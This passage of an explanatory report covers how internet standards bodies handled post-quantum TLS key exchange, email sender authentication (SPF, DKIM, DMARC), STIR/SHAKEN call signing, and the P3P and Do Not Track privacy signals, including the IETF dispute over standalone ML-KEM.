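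The server picks a random value *m* and further small numbers *r*, *e₁* and *e₂*. It sends back u = Aᵀr + e₁ and v = t·r + e₂ + m′, where m′ is *m* scaled up so that each bit is much larger than the errors. The browser computes v − s·u. The large terms cancel, leaving m′ plus a little noise, which the browser rounds away. Both sides then derive a 32-byte secret from *m*.

In the usual hybrid, the browser and server also run X25519, a common form of Diffie-Hellman. They join the two resulting secrets end to end and derive the session's keys from the whole string. An attacker with only one secret lacks 32 bytes of the input and cannot compute the keys. The traffic therefore stays secret if a quantum computer breaks X25519 or a mathematical attack breaks ML-KEM, but not if both happen.

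| Key exchange | Browser sends | Server sends |
|---|---|---|
| X25519 alone | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 alone | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes |
| Hybrid of the two | 1,216 bytes | 1,120 bytes |

Most of the hybrid's overhead comes from ML-KEM, which adds more than a kilobyte in each direction. The browser's first message often no longer fits in one network packet, and some older equipment handles that badly. Dropping X25519 from the hybrid would remove less than 3% of the bytes and a fraction of a millisecond of computing.

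### Deployment came before the standard

A few large companies enabled the hybrid on behalf of their users. Cloudflare enabled an early version on its servers in 2022, Google turned it on by default in desktop Chrome in April 2024, and Mozilla and Apple followed. By November 2025, Cloudflare saw post-quantum encryption in about 50% of browsers, up from 20% a year earlier, according to figures that the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein cites on his website, cr.yp.to. All of those connections used a hybrid.

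The IETF published its standard for these hybrids, *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2026), in August 2026. About half of browsers had therefore adopted the technology at least nine months earlier, working from drafts. *Post-Quantum Encryption* (Aleinikov, 2026), an engineer's guide from late November, describes websites' own servers as lagging behind browsers. A page may therefore have post-quantum encryption between the browser and a service such as Cloudflare, but not between Cloudflare and the site's own server.

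The hybrid does not protect the certificates and signatures that prove a server's identity. An attacker would need a quantum computer at the time of connection to forge them, so recording traffic now does not help, and replacing them is less urgent. Replacing them is also harder, because certificate issuers, public logs and browsers would all have to change and the new signatures are larger. A signature made with ML-DSA, NIST's main replacement, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with about 64 for a common older kind, and one handshake carries several. The IESG approved a document on using ML-DSA in TLS in July 2026. The IETF's *Post-Quantum Authentication*, which announced a workshop for that October, acknowledged that authentication "has not moved nearly as far" as key exchange.

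### Why cryptographers distrust the NSA

The NSA protects the US government's communications and intercepts other people's. In 2006, NIST standardized Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. TLS and most other security protocols depend on random numbers to generate keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. From an internal number *s*, it outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of *sQ*, and it takes its next internal number from *sP*. If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P = dQ*, that person can try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits and recover *sQ*. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *sP*, which is enough to predict everything the generator will produce next. The output looks nearly random to anyone who doesn't know *d*.

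Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007, but NIST did not drop the generator until 2014. Between those dates, Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents describing a program that cost about a quarter of a billion dollars a year. *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (Bernstein, 2025) quotes one of the program's goals: "Influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept *d*, but cryptographers widely regard the generator as a backdoor.

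In May 2014, the IETF responded to the disclosures with RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*. The RFC treats mass surveillance as a technical attack, whatever the motive, and commits the IETF to designing protocols that make such surveillance harder where possible. It does not bar intelligence agencies from IETF work, and NSA staff continued to take part.

### Fifteen months to a finding of consensus

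On April 1, 2025, the chairs of the TLS working group asked whether to adopt a draft defining standalone ML-KEM. Its author, Deirdre Connolly, was the group's third chair and recused herself. Two weeks later the other two, Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, declared consensus. Paul Wouters, the Area Director responsible for the group, later counted 23 people in favor, 6 against and 1 undecided. Bernstein counts 20 in favor, 2 conditionally in favor and 7 against. By both counts, about three quarters supported adoption. Supporters included employees of the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ.

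Bernstein, who designed X25519 and had helped submit rivals of ML-KEM to NIST's competition, challenged the finding within days. *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026) gives his account of what followed. He complained to the Area Directors in June, and Wouters declined to consider the substance. He appealed to the IESG in August. On October 1, the IESG told him that one paragraph made his complaint invalid and that he should file again with the Area Directors. He refiled without the paragraph, but Wouters rejected the new version for not following a format in an IESG statement also dated October 1. Later that month, the chairs put Bernstein's mailing-list posts under moderation for 30 days, citing "disruptive behavior" (Bernstein, in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*).

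On November 1, the IESG asked Wouters to decide whether the chairs had properly found rough consensus. He answered the same day that they had. The ruling had taken more than six months. Wouters had publicly defended the chairs' decision in April, so the IESG should have given the question to someone else, even if he was right.

The group then held three last calls on publishing the draft.

| Last call | Support and opposition | Result |
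|---|---|---|
| November 5–26, 2025 | More opposition and less support than at adoption, according to Bernstein | Chairs found no consensus to publish the text as it stood |
| February 12–27, 2026 | 21 for and 22 against, by Bernstein's count | Chairs later held another call |
| June 24–July 8, 2026 | 82 against, by Bernstein's count; chairs published no totals | Chairs declared rough consensus |

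Many newcomers took part in the third call. Six NSA employees supported publication, and at least one of them had never written to the list before, according to Bernstein's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026). Bernstein had put up a web page telling members of the public how to join the list and object. During the call, the chairs again moderated his posts, and on June 30 the Internet Architecture Board denied his latest appeal.

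Salowey announced rough consensus on July 19. He wrote that "roughly 7/10" of earlier participants and people with demonstrated expertise supported publication. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads a post-quantum team at the European Commission, asked for the numbers and the method of weighing them. Salowey replied that the emails were public and that the chairs would release no further analysis. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that supporters outnumbered opponents overall, while Bernstein maintains that they made up less than half of those who spoke.

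The IESG opened the IETF-wide last call on July 30, with comments due by August 13. A reviewer from the IETF's security directorate rated the draft "Ready". Despite the appeals, by early November 2026 the IESG had approved the draft and it was in the queue for final editing, the last stage before publication.

### The arguments over publication

Opponents cite SIKE, another candidate in NIST's competition. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested it on what Bernstein estimates were tens of millions of real connections. In 2022, researchers broke it with an ordinary computer, and a later attack broke larger keys in 11 seconds. The users' data stayed safe because the test used a hybrid. By Bernstein's count, researchers have broken 48% of the 69 methods in the competition's first round. A similar break of ML-KEM would expose every recorded standalone session. Roberto Avanzi, one of ML-KEM's designers,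 wrote that he would not trust it exclusively and that the time X25519 adds "is not significant".

Wouters found it odd to argue that the world must move to post-quantum methods immediately and also that those methods might be fundamentally flawed. Bernstein's answer is that ML-KEM protects against a future quantum computer, while X25519 protects against a mistake in ML-KEM. This is convincing, and few supporters of the draft disputed the value of the hybrid as a default. The argument was mostly about whether to publish instructions for using ML-KEM alone.

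Viktor Dukhovni, who favored publication, made that case in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026). The standalone ML-KEM document is Informational, not a standard. The hybrid with X25519 is on the standards track and is marked as recommended in the registry of TLS options, where standalone ML-KEM is marked "N". OpenSSL already supports both but enables only the hybrid by default, so standalone ML-KEM has to be turned on at both ends of a connection. Dukhovni thought that blocking the document might have delayed the use of standalone ML-KEM but would not have prevented it, and would have left programmers without a clear specification. Two other standards bodies had asked the IETF to publish the document, and a third wanted stable references for its own work.

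Other supporters argued that X25519 will become useless once quantum computers can break it cheaply, and that some buyers want to skip the intermediate step. They also rejected the comparison with Dual_EC_DRBG, since ML-KEM came out of an open international competition. *NSA and IETF, Part 2* (2025), an online discussion, notes that the NSA requires the same algorithm to protect its own top-secret information. Williams (2025), in *NSA up to their old tricks*, accepts the published argument that ML-KEM contains no backdoor, but notes that Bernstein never alleged one and claims instead that ML-KEM might have a weakness nobody has found.

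The "N" is a weaker safeguard than "not recommended" suggests. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) quotes the official definition: the IETF "has made no statement about the suitability" of the option. The registry has a separate mark for options that the IETF discourages, which the working group did not use here. The cryptographer Tanja Lange objected that readers would take any RFC as an endorsement, regardless of how the registry marked the option. That seems likely for purchasing managers, who may look for an RFC number and never check the registry.

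The objections did change the text. After the third call, Connolly added the definition of "N". She also added a warning prompted by Jacob Appelbaum, who had pointed out that the browser recovers the server's random value *m* exactly. If the server's random number generator had a flaw like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, an attacker could use that value to help predict later ones. Dukhovni replied that the remedy is a better generator. The hybrid carries the same risk because it also contains ML-KEM.

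### Influence, capture and the counting of opinions

The NSA influenced the outcome mainly as a customer. It sets the encryption rules for US national security systems, and one of its employees told an IETF list that the agency did not expect to support hybrids in them. A Cisco employee explained his company's position: "that's what they're willing to buy. Hence, Cisco will implement it". He did not name the buyer, but Bernstein reasonably takes it to be the NSA. NIST's rules did not force the choice, since they allow hybrids that contain ML-KEM. Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) reports that in October NIST confirmed a route to certifying them.

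Bernstein goes further and calls the process corrupt. He says nine of the IESG's 14 members have ties to the US military or its suppliers. One is Deb Cooley, the Area Director now responsible for the TLS group, who retired from the NSA in 2024. These ties are good reasons for recusal, but they do not show why anyone voted as they did. Many supporters were respected cryptographers who had technical reasons for their position.

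This report uses "capture" only for cases in which users lost out, and so far no such users have been identified. Browsers use the hybrid, and a site's visitors would get standalone ML-KEM only if their own software offered it, whereas the key sharing that critics of the banks feared would have been hidden from them. Users would be harmed if large suppliers, to satisfy one customer, made standalone ML-KEM the default for all customers and ML-KEM then failed.

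It is less clear whether a refusal would have achieved anything. In a 2022 document, the NSA said that hybrids "may be allowed or required due to protocol standards", so it had once been prepared to follow the IETF. The agency removed that sentence from the December 2024 version. By the time of the last calls, standalone ML-KEM had its own entries in the TLS registry and working software, so a refusal would probably have caused delay and some extra cost.

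The finding of rough consensus is harder to defend than the document itself. Chairs need some way to discount participants recruited by either side. But these chairs told participants to say only whether they supported publication, and later said they had judged the quality of the arguments. They also gave a fraction for a group they had selected themselves, then declined to say who was in it. Bernstein's 82 objectors do not settle the matter either, since rough consensus is not decided by a headcount. Ivezic, who thinks the working group reached a defensible answer, faults the chairs for not explaining how they chose the group or why they considered each main objection answered. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot check whether the chairs applied the rough consensus rule correctly.

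## Proving who sent an email or placed a call

A browser checks a website's certificate before it shows the page. For decades, mail servers had no comparable way to check who sent an email, and phone companies could not check the number a call came from. Whoever sent the email or placed the call also supplied the address or number, and the recipient's equipment displayed whatever was supplied. Engineers have since added checks to both systems, and large mailbox providers and the US government have pushed senders and phone companies to use them.

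### Why anyone could forge a sender

The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which moves mail between servers, dates from 1982, when the network had a few hundred machines, mostly at universities and research laboratories. The sending server first sends a return address and the recipients' addresses, together called the envelope. It then sends the message, which begins with headers such as From and Subject. Mail programs show the From line and normally hide the envelope. SMTP does not require the return address to match the From address, and it gives the receiving server no way to tell whether the sender has a right to use either.

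Honest senders also rely on mismatched addresses. A newsletter company puts its client's name in the From line and collects undeliverable mail at its own address. A mailing list forwards a member's message under the member's name. Banning mismatched addresses would have stopped both practices.

Earlier standards let individuals sign their own mail, but few people used them because both correspondents needed keys and compatible software. Later standards verify only the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, so the companies that run mail servers can handle the process for their users.

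### Three checks on one forged message

Suppose a criminal wants Ana to believe that an invoice comes from her bank, whose domain is bank.example. In the simplest attack, the criminal puts the bank's domain both on the email's envelope and in its From line.

Ana's mail provider can catch this with the Sender Policy Framework (SPF). The bank uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains, to publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The provider takes the domain from the envelope, fetches that domain's list and finds that the criminal's server is not on it. But the criminal can register crook.example, list the same server as a permitted sender and write crook.example on the envelope. The message then passes because SPF covers only the envelope, even though the From line still shows the bank.

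DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) uses a signature instead. The bank's server computes a checksum over the text and some of the headers, signs it with a private key and adds the signature in a header that names the bank's domain. Ana's provider fetches the matching public key from DNS to check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the bank's key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. The criminal cannot produce one for bank.example, but can leave the signature out, as some honest senders do, or add a valid signature for crook.example.

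The invoice can therefore pass both checks, because both verified crook.example, a domain Ana never sees. A third protocol, DMARC, closes this gap by tying the checks to the From line. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, give the current rules. In outline, Ana's provider does the following:

1. It takes the domain from the From line, bank.example.
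2. It looks up _dmarc.bank.example in DNS, where the bank has published its policy.
3. It runs SPF and DKIM and notes which domains passed.
4. It passes the message if at least one of those domains matches the one in the From line. By default, a related domain such as mail.bank.example also counts as a match.
5. If none matches, it considers the bank's request, which can be "none" (no preference), "quarantine" (treat the message as suspicious) or "reject".

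The invoice fails at step 4. The provider may still decide how to handle the message, since the policy is only a request. The bank can also ask providers for regular reports on who is sending mail in its name. These often reveal the bank's own forgotten systems as well as forgers.

The criminal has other options, though.

| What the criminal does | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes bank.example on the envelope and in the From line | Fail | No signature | Fail |
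| Writes crook.example on the envelope, bank.example in the From line | Pass | Pass, for crook.example | Fail |
| Registers bank-billing.example and uses it throughout | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sends from crook.example with "Ana's Bank" as the display name | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Takes over a real account at bank.example | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In the last three rows, the message really did come from the domain in its From line.

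### Microsoft's patents and the end of MARID

The IETF first tried to agree on a sender check in 2004, in a working group called MARID. The group's schedule called for a finished document by August (IETF, 2004). The leading proposal, Sender ID, combined SPF with a Microsoft method for identifying a message's most recent sender from its headers. Headers are closer to what the reader sees than the envelope, which SPF checks.

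Microsoft had applied for patents on the method. Its updated patent notice to the IETF, Sandbo (2004), lists applications in the US, Europe, Japan, China, South Korea and India that would probably cover anyone who implemented the two main drafts together. Microsoft offered a free license, but each developer had to sign it and could not pass the rights on. Cover Pages (2004), an archive of standards news, explains that these terms clashed with open-source licenses, which give anyone who receives a program the same rights to it without signing anything further.

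On September 2, the Apache Software Foundation told the group in an open letter, *Sender ID position* (2004), that it could not deploy Sender ID in its products, which included the spam filter SpamAssassin. Within days, Debian, a volunteer project that distributes the Linux operating system, also refused. Much of the internet's mail passed through open-source software, so these refusals badly damaged the proposal.

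The group's chairs found no consensus for deploying Sender ID, blamed the patent claims and suggested splitting off Microsoft's method, according to Internet News' *MARID Floats Sender ID Compromise*. Members working on a compromise reopened technical disputes that the group had thought settled, CBS News' *Patent Spat Kills Anti-Spam Plan* reported. AOL, Sender ID's biggest supporter apart from Microsoft, withdrew its support. The IETF closed the group on September 22. Hardie (2004), the responsible Area Director, wrote in the closing message that participants should put their energy into "gathering deployment experience".

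The patents were only one cause. Internet News' *IETF Shutters E-Mail Working Group* quotes Hardie as saying that participants had disagreed "from the outset" about what the DNS record should contain and how servers should check it, so the group might well have failed anyway. Microsoft did not get its standard, so this was not a successful capture. But its license terms helped defeat the proposal with the most commercial support, and users went longer without a common check.

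*Sender ID Rises From the Dead, Spooky Patent and All* (Seltzer, 2004) reports that by late October, Microsoft and SPF's lead author, Meng Wong, had put together a version of Sender ID outside the group that satisfied AOL. In 2006 the IETF published SPF and Sender ID as competing Experimental documents. Sender ID fell out of use, and SPF became a Proposed Standard only in April 2014, ten years after MARID began. Standardizing DKIM was easier. Yahoo and Cisco merged their separate designs, the IETF published the result in 2007, and DKIM is now a full Internet Standard.

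### How DMARC became a standard after 14 years

SPF and DKIM left open which of a message's addresses matters most and what to do with mail that fails. PayPal, a frequent target of forgers, arranged privately for Yahoo, and later Google, to block mail that claimed to come from PayPal but failed the checks. In January 2012, PayPal and a group of other companies, including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, AOL and Bank of America, published DMARC, which settled both questions and let any domain owner make the same request through DNS.

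DMARC got an RFC number in 2015, but only as an Informational document, published as an independent submission without IETF endorsement, as The Rejected Folder's *New RFC 9989 for DMARC and updated guidance for postmasters* (2026) points out. An IETF working group began revising it in earnest in 2019, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). Herr and Levine posted their final draft in April 2025, and the revision became a Proposed Standard on May 20, 2026, 14 years after the largest mailbox providers began using the protocol. That gap is much longer than the one between the first post-quantum connections and their standard. Existing DMARC records mostly continue to work unchanged.

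### Yahoo's policy and the broken mailing lists

DMARC's designers mainly wanted to protect companies such as banks, which send mail straight to their customers. In April 2014, Yahoo applied a "reject" policy to yahoo.com, a domain that ordinary people use for their email. Criminals had obtained Yahoo users' address books and were emailing the contacts in those users' names. The policy stopped much of that mail but also broke mailing lists.

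Suppose Bob, a Yahoo user, posts to a gardening list. The list's server puts the list's name in the subject line, adds a footer and sends the message to every subscriber. SPF passes for the list's domain, but that domain does not match yahoo.com. Bob's DKIM signature no longer verifies because the list changed the text. The message fails DMARC, so any provider that follows Yahoo's policy refuses it. List software often treats repeated refusals as a sign that a subscriber's address is dead and removes the subscriber. People who had never used Yahoo could lose their subscriptions because Bob had posted. AOL adopted the same policy later that month.

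Developers of list software responded by making it rewrite the From line. Some lists put their own address there, and others alter the author's, so that bob@example.com becomes something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The list's domain now matches and the message passes, but readers no longer see the author's real address. Herr and Levine call these workarounds "far from ideal" and report that list operators have accepted them as unavoidable.

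In 2019 the IETF published a more ambitious repair, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), as an Experimental protocol. A server that forwards a message records which checks the message passed on arrival, then signs that record. The final provider can then accept Bob's message because it was genuine when it reached the list. But the provider has to trust the list's server, because a spammer can sign a false record just as easily. Neither ARC nor any similar method had come into wide use by May 2026.

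The 2026 standard tells domains whose users might post to mailing lists not to publish "reject", and it forbids providers from refusing a message solely because of such a policy. In it, Herr and Levine concede that few providers take this care, and that "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that". Yahoo's decision protected its own users and the people they wrote to, but most of the harm fell on list operators and subscribers elsewhere, who had no say in it. The standards body could document the damage but had no way to reverse it.

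### What the mailbox providers' rules changed

In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy, and make the domain in the From line match one that had passed SPF or DKIM. Google set the threshold at about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer mailboxes, such as Outlook.com, in May 2025. All three companies accepted a DMARC policy of "none".

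The *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) by EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC tools, covers the 1.8 million most popular domains. The share with a valid DMARC record rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026. Most of the growth therefore came around the time of the Google and Yahoo rules. Microsoft's rules added less growth, and possibly none, probably because many bulk senders had already complied.

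Far fewer domains ask providers to act on failures. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found DMARC records on 458,467 of the top million domains in July 2026, but only 46.9% of those domains asked providers to quarantine or reject all failing mail. The most common record, on 58,064 domains, contained only a policy of "none", with no address for reports. Berezin concludes that the 2024 rules led senders to publish records but not to enforce them.

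EasyDMARC counted 233,249 domains with an enforcing DMARC policy in 2023 and 411,935 in early 2026 (DMARC Report, 2026). Their share of all domains with a DMARC record stayed at roughly 44%. None of the rules required an enforcing policy, so it is unclear how much of the growth they caused.

The US government had asked for more in 2017, when it ordered civilian federal agencies to adopt DMARC and move to "reject" within a year. Adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in 18 months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). Agencies are few and answer to one authority, so a mailbox provider could not expect the same speed from millions of senders. Google and Yahoo also had reason to be cautious, because a domain that switches to "reject" too early can lose its own legitimate mail. Herr and Levine recommend at least a month at "none", then at least another month at "quarantine", while the owner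 studies the reports. But *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (Chenard, 2026) found that 20.7% of the popular domains with DMARC had given no address for the regular summary reports, so their owners don't receive them.

Whether most of the world uses DMARC depends on what one counts. DMARCguard's *DMARC enforcement gap* (2026) collects estimates that range from 14.9% of 73 million domains to 78% of the domains one vendor tracks. The share is higher when counting messages instead of domains. About 89% of the mail that Cloudflare processed in early 2026 passed DMARC. A few large senders account for much of the world's mail, and most of them set up authentication properly. Measured by messages, and in EasyDMARC's sample of popular domains, majority use came before the standard.

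The providers' leverage is also growing, because a sender that Google and Microsoft both reject can reach far fewer people than it could a decade ago. Berezin found that the two companies now handle incoming mail for 38.6% of the popular domains that receive email. The share running their own mail servers halved between 2016 and 2026, to 22.4%.

### Which frauds became harder

When a bank enforces DMARC, criminals can no longer rely on large email providers to deliver mail forged with the bank's exact domain. This especially helps brands that forgers used to copy every day. The size of the benefit is unknown because counts of DNS records show what domain owners requested, but not how much forged mail reached readers before and after.

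The standard does not try to cover the other frauds in the table about Ana's invoice. Herr and Levine place look-alike domains and false display names out of scope, and describe false display names as increasingly common. Many phone apps show only the display name, so Ana may never see the address. A hijacked account is worse, because the message comes from the right server with a valid signature and may arrive in the middle of a real conversation. Spammers can also buy a domain for a few dollars, publish all three records and pass every check.

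Reported US losses from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, rose from about $1.3 billion in 2018 to about $2.8 billion in 2024, according to the FBI. More victims may be reporting, and losses might have been higher without DMARC, but criminals clearly found other ways to commit this fraud.

Authentication makes spam filters more useful. A provider that knows a message really came from bank.example can take the domain's past conduct into account, and forgers can no longer damage the bank's reputation. The filter still has to judge whether the message is spam because, in Herr and Levine's terms, a DMARC pass is not evidence of the merits of the message or of the domain's owner.

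### Signing phone calls

Phone companies faced the same problem once calls moved to internet equipment, which made it cheap to place millions of calls and easy to show any number on caller ID. An IETF working group called STIR developed a way to sign the caller's number. The industry group ATIS, working with the SIP Forum, then wrote SHAKEN, which specifies how phone companies should use it. Congress made the combination, STIR/SHAKEN, mandatory in a 2019 law, and large US providers had to start signing calls by June 30, 2021.

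The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, describes the system in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), rules it proposed in May. The caller's provider creates a record containing the calling number and a grade for how much the provider knows about the caller. It signs the record and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, along with the location of its certificate. The recipient's provider fetches the certificate, verifies the signature and can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it suspicious.

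TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, reports in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) how often calls with each grade reached its customers' networks and how many of those calls were robocalls.

| Grade | What the provider claims | Share of all calls | Robocalls within the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
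| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It cannot vouch for the caller, for example because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

In total, 54.8% of calls arrived signed. That is more than the three grades add up to, and TransNexus does not explain the difference. The share was the highest TransNexus had recorded, up from 44.4% the previous December, but it is still low given that the law has required signing for five years. The signature travels only over internet-based phone networks, so a call that crosses older equipment on the way loses it. But TNS (2025), another vendor, found that the largest carriers signed and verified 84% of the traffic between them in the first half of 2025.

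### Why a verified caller may still be dishonest

The grades are somewhat informative, since a call graded C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as one graded A. But grade A was so common that, by TransNexus's figures, roughly four in ten signed robocalls had it. Among the ten providers with the highest proportion of robocalls, 71% of signed calls were graded A.

Some of these grades were false. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 robocalls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice and displayed a forged number. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance about the numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that forged the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. TNS told the FCC that smaller carriers had given an A to 57% of their calls from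 invalid numbers, compared with about 8% for certain top carriers. Most of these figures come from companies and trade groups that want stricter rules or sell related services, but they are consistent with each other.

Under DMARC, the bank decides which servers may use its domain. The phone system is weaker because the caller's provider decides whether its own paying customer has a right to the number. ATIS lets each provider define what counts as a legitimate right, on the theory that carelessness will hurt a provider's reputation, but a small provider that earns its money from robocallers has little reputation to protect.

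An outside body could remove such a provider, as browser makers removed DigiNotar. The industry's Governance Authority can revoke a provider's permission to sign calls. It told the FCC that the only providers it had permanently removed on its own initiative were those that failed to pay their fees or to supply the revenue data used to calculate them. The FCC's May proposals would require the Authority to investigate suspicious signers, act faster and report every quarter. Browser makers had a stronger motive to act because a false certificate endangered their own users.

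Even an accurate A grade would not be enough to decide whether to answer a call. The FCC acknowledged in its *Call Branding FNPRM* (2025) that the system can help flag a forged number but does not identify the caller. A fraudster can rent a real number and make calls with valid signatures. Others use SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and place calls through ordinary mobile subscriptions. In February 2026, TNS cited SIM boxes as one reason for declining trust in grade A.

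The effect on nuisance calls is uncertain. The FCC received 906,622 robocall complaints from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. But complaints are a poor measure because people may stop reporting calls or answering them. The FCC also changed many other robocall rules in the same years, which could also explain a decrease. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that Americans still receive billions of illegal robocalls each month.

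A verified identity discourages fraud only if its owner faces consequences for misconduct. Someone must record how each sender behaves and be willing to block the bad ones, and new identities must be hard enough to get that a blocked sender can't return the next day. Mailbox providers track and block bad senders fairly well because spam drives away their own users, and they treat unfamiliar domains with suspicion. Most of the companies that sign phone calls profit from those calls, so they have less reason to block bad callers. The same conditions will determine how much website owners gain from the cryptographic identities that engineers are now designing for web crawlers.

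## Asking websites not to track: P3P, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

A commercial web page usually loads material such as advertisements, measurement scripts and invisible one-pixel images from companies its visitors have never heard of. Each time the browser fetches one, the company that supplies it can read a cookie it set earlier. This lets the company recognize the same browser on thousands of sites and build a profile of what the user reads and buys. TLS does not prevent this, because the tracking company is at one end of the encrypted connection.

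Since the late 1990s, engineers have tried three times to let software handle people's tracking preferences, so that nobody has to read every site's privacy policy. Many websites misdescribed their practices under P3P, and nearly all of them ignored Do Not Track. Global Privacy Control is almost identical to Do Not Track, but several US states have made it binding. In recent measurements, about half of the sites tested responded to it correctly.

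### P3P and the meaningless privacy codes

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) became a W3C Recommendation in 2002. *Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) traces it to a prototype shown in 1997 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. A site published its privacy policy as a structured file, and the browser compared the file with the user's settings. To save time, a site could also send a compact policy with each cookie, written as a string of short codes such as TEL for telemarketing or PHY for information that could locate someone in the physical world.

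Microsoft's Internet Explorer gave companies a reason to send these codes. By default, versions 6 to 8 rejected a third-party cookie, meaning one from a company other than the site being visited, if it came without a compact policy. They also rejected it if the policy stated that the company collected identifying information without offering a choice. But the browser only looked for unacceptable combinations of codes. It skipped codes it did not recognize and did not check for missing ones, so it accepted cookies whose policy was a meaningless string.

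Many companies sent faulty or meaningless policies. In the Carnegie Mellon study *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 sites and checked them automatically for invalid, missing and contradictory codes. They found errors at 11,176 sites, about a third, and Internet Explorer would have accepted the cookies from 98% of those. Amazon's entire policy was the invented code "AMZN", and Facebook's had been "HONK" in 2009. Microsoft's support pages recommended the string "CAO PSA OUR" as a workaround for a cookie-blocking problem, although it lacked required codes. The researchers found that string 2,756 times.

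Some of these errors were typing mistakes, and a few domains that hosted many sites inflated the total. Counting each domain once reduces the error rate to 24%. But the program could not detect false statements that were correctly formatted. One string that a blog post recommended for getting a cookie past any privacy setting appeared 4,360 times without formal errors. The researchers inspected 30 of the sites that used it. Half had no readable privacy policy, and none of the policies they found matched the codes.

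The FTC probably had the authority to treat false codes as deception, and in 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding. But as of 2010, the FTC had never brought a case over one. Companies responded to Microsoft's demand, as they later did to the demand for DMARC records, by publishing the minimum that would be accepted. Microsoft dropped P3P in 2016.

### A header with no agreed meaning

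Do Not Track reversed the roles, with the browser sending a preference and the site expected to act on it. In 2009, the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a Firefox add-on that attached two extra lines, called headers, to every request. One was for asking companies not to use the data for targeted advertising, and the other was for asking them not to track at all. Soghoian wanted both because many advertising companies let people opt out of the targeting but kept collecting the data.

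The surviving version was a single header, "DNT: 1", which asked sites not to track the user. A 0 meant that the user agreed to tracking, and no header meant that the user had stated no preference. *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* (Hoyt, 2020) quotes Soghoian as saying that Stamm built the first prototype in a few minutes. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari supported the header by April 2011, and Chrome followed in November 2012.

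The W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group first met in September 2011. Advertisers had a strong reason to attend. Mike O'Neill, an invited expert in the group, recalled in the comments on W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* that President Obama had threatened legislation if the online industry did not come up with a mechanism. The group divided its work into one document on the header and another on what a company had to do when it received the header. The header document was fairly easy. For the other, the group had to answer the question "But opt out of what?", as Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who helped develop Do Not Track, put it in Stanford CIS's *'Do not track'?*.

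Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting browsing data. The industry's proposal allowed collection for any of a list of business purposes. Web Policy's *The Trouble with ID Cookies* (2012) presents the advocates' view that these exceptions "totally swallow the rule" and that the proposal barred little more than targeted advertisements. Critics therefore called it "Do Not Target". Users would see fewer personalized advertisements while companies kept recording the same browsing history. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) feared that a weak standard would let the industry tell legislators it had solved the problem, with little reason to change its practices.

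The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which represents the main US advertising associations, made the industry's case in a letter that AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits 'Do Not Track' Group* prints in full. The DAA complained that after two years the group had not defined "tracking" or the harm it meant to prevent. It said the W3C could build consensus on "complex technology issues, not complex public policy matters". It argued that the industry already let people opt out through its own program, whose icon appeared on more than a trillion advertisements a month.

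Smaller advertising companies had another objection. In AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocates in W3C Group Reach for Do Not Track Cyanide Pill*, Alan Chapell, an industry consultant, said the draft favored giants such as Google and Apple, which deal with consumers directly. The objection was serious because the rules restricted third parties but let a site keep using data about its own visitors. A company with a popular site would therefore lose less than one that only placed advertisements on other people's sites.

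### Microsoft's default and the departures of 2013

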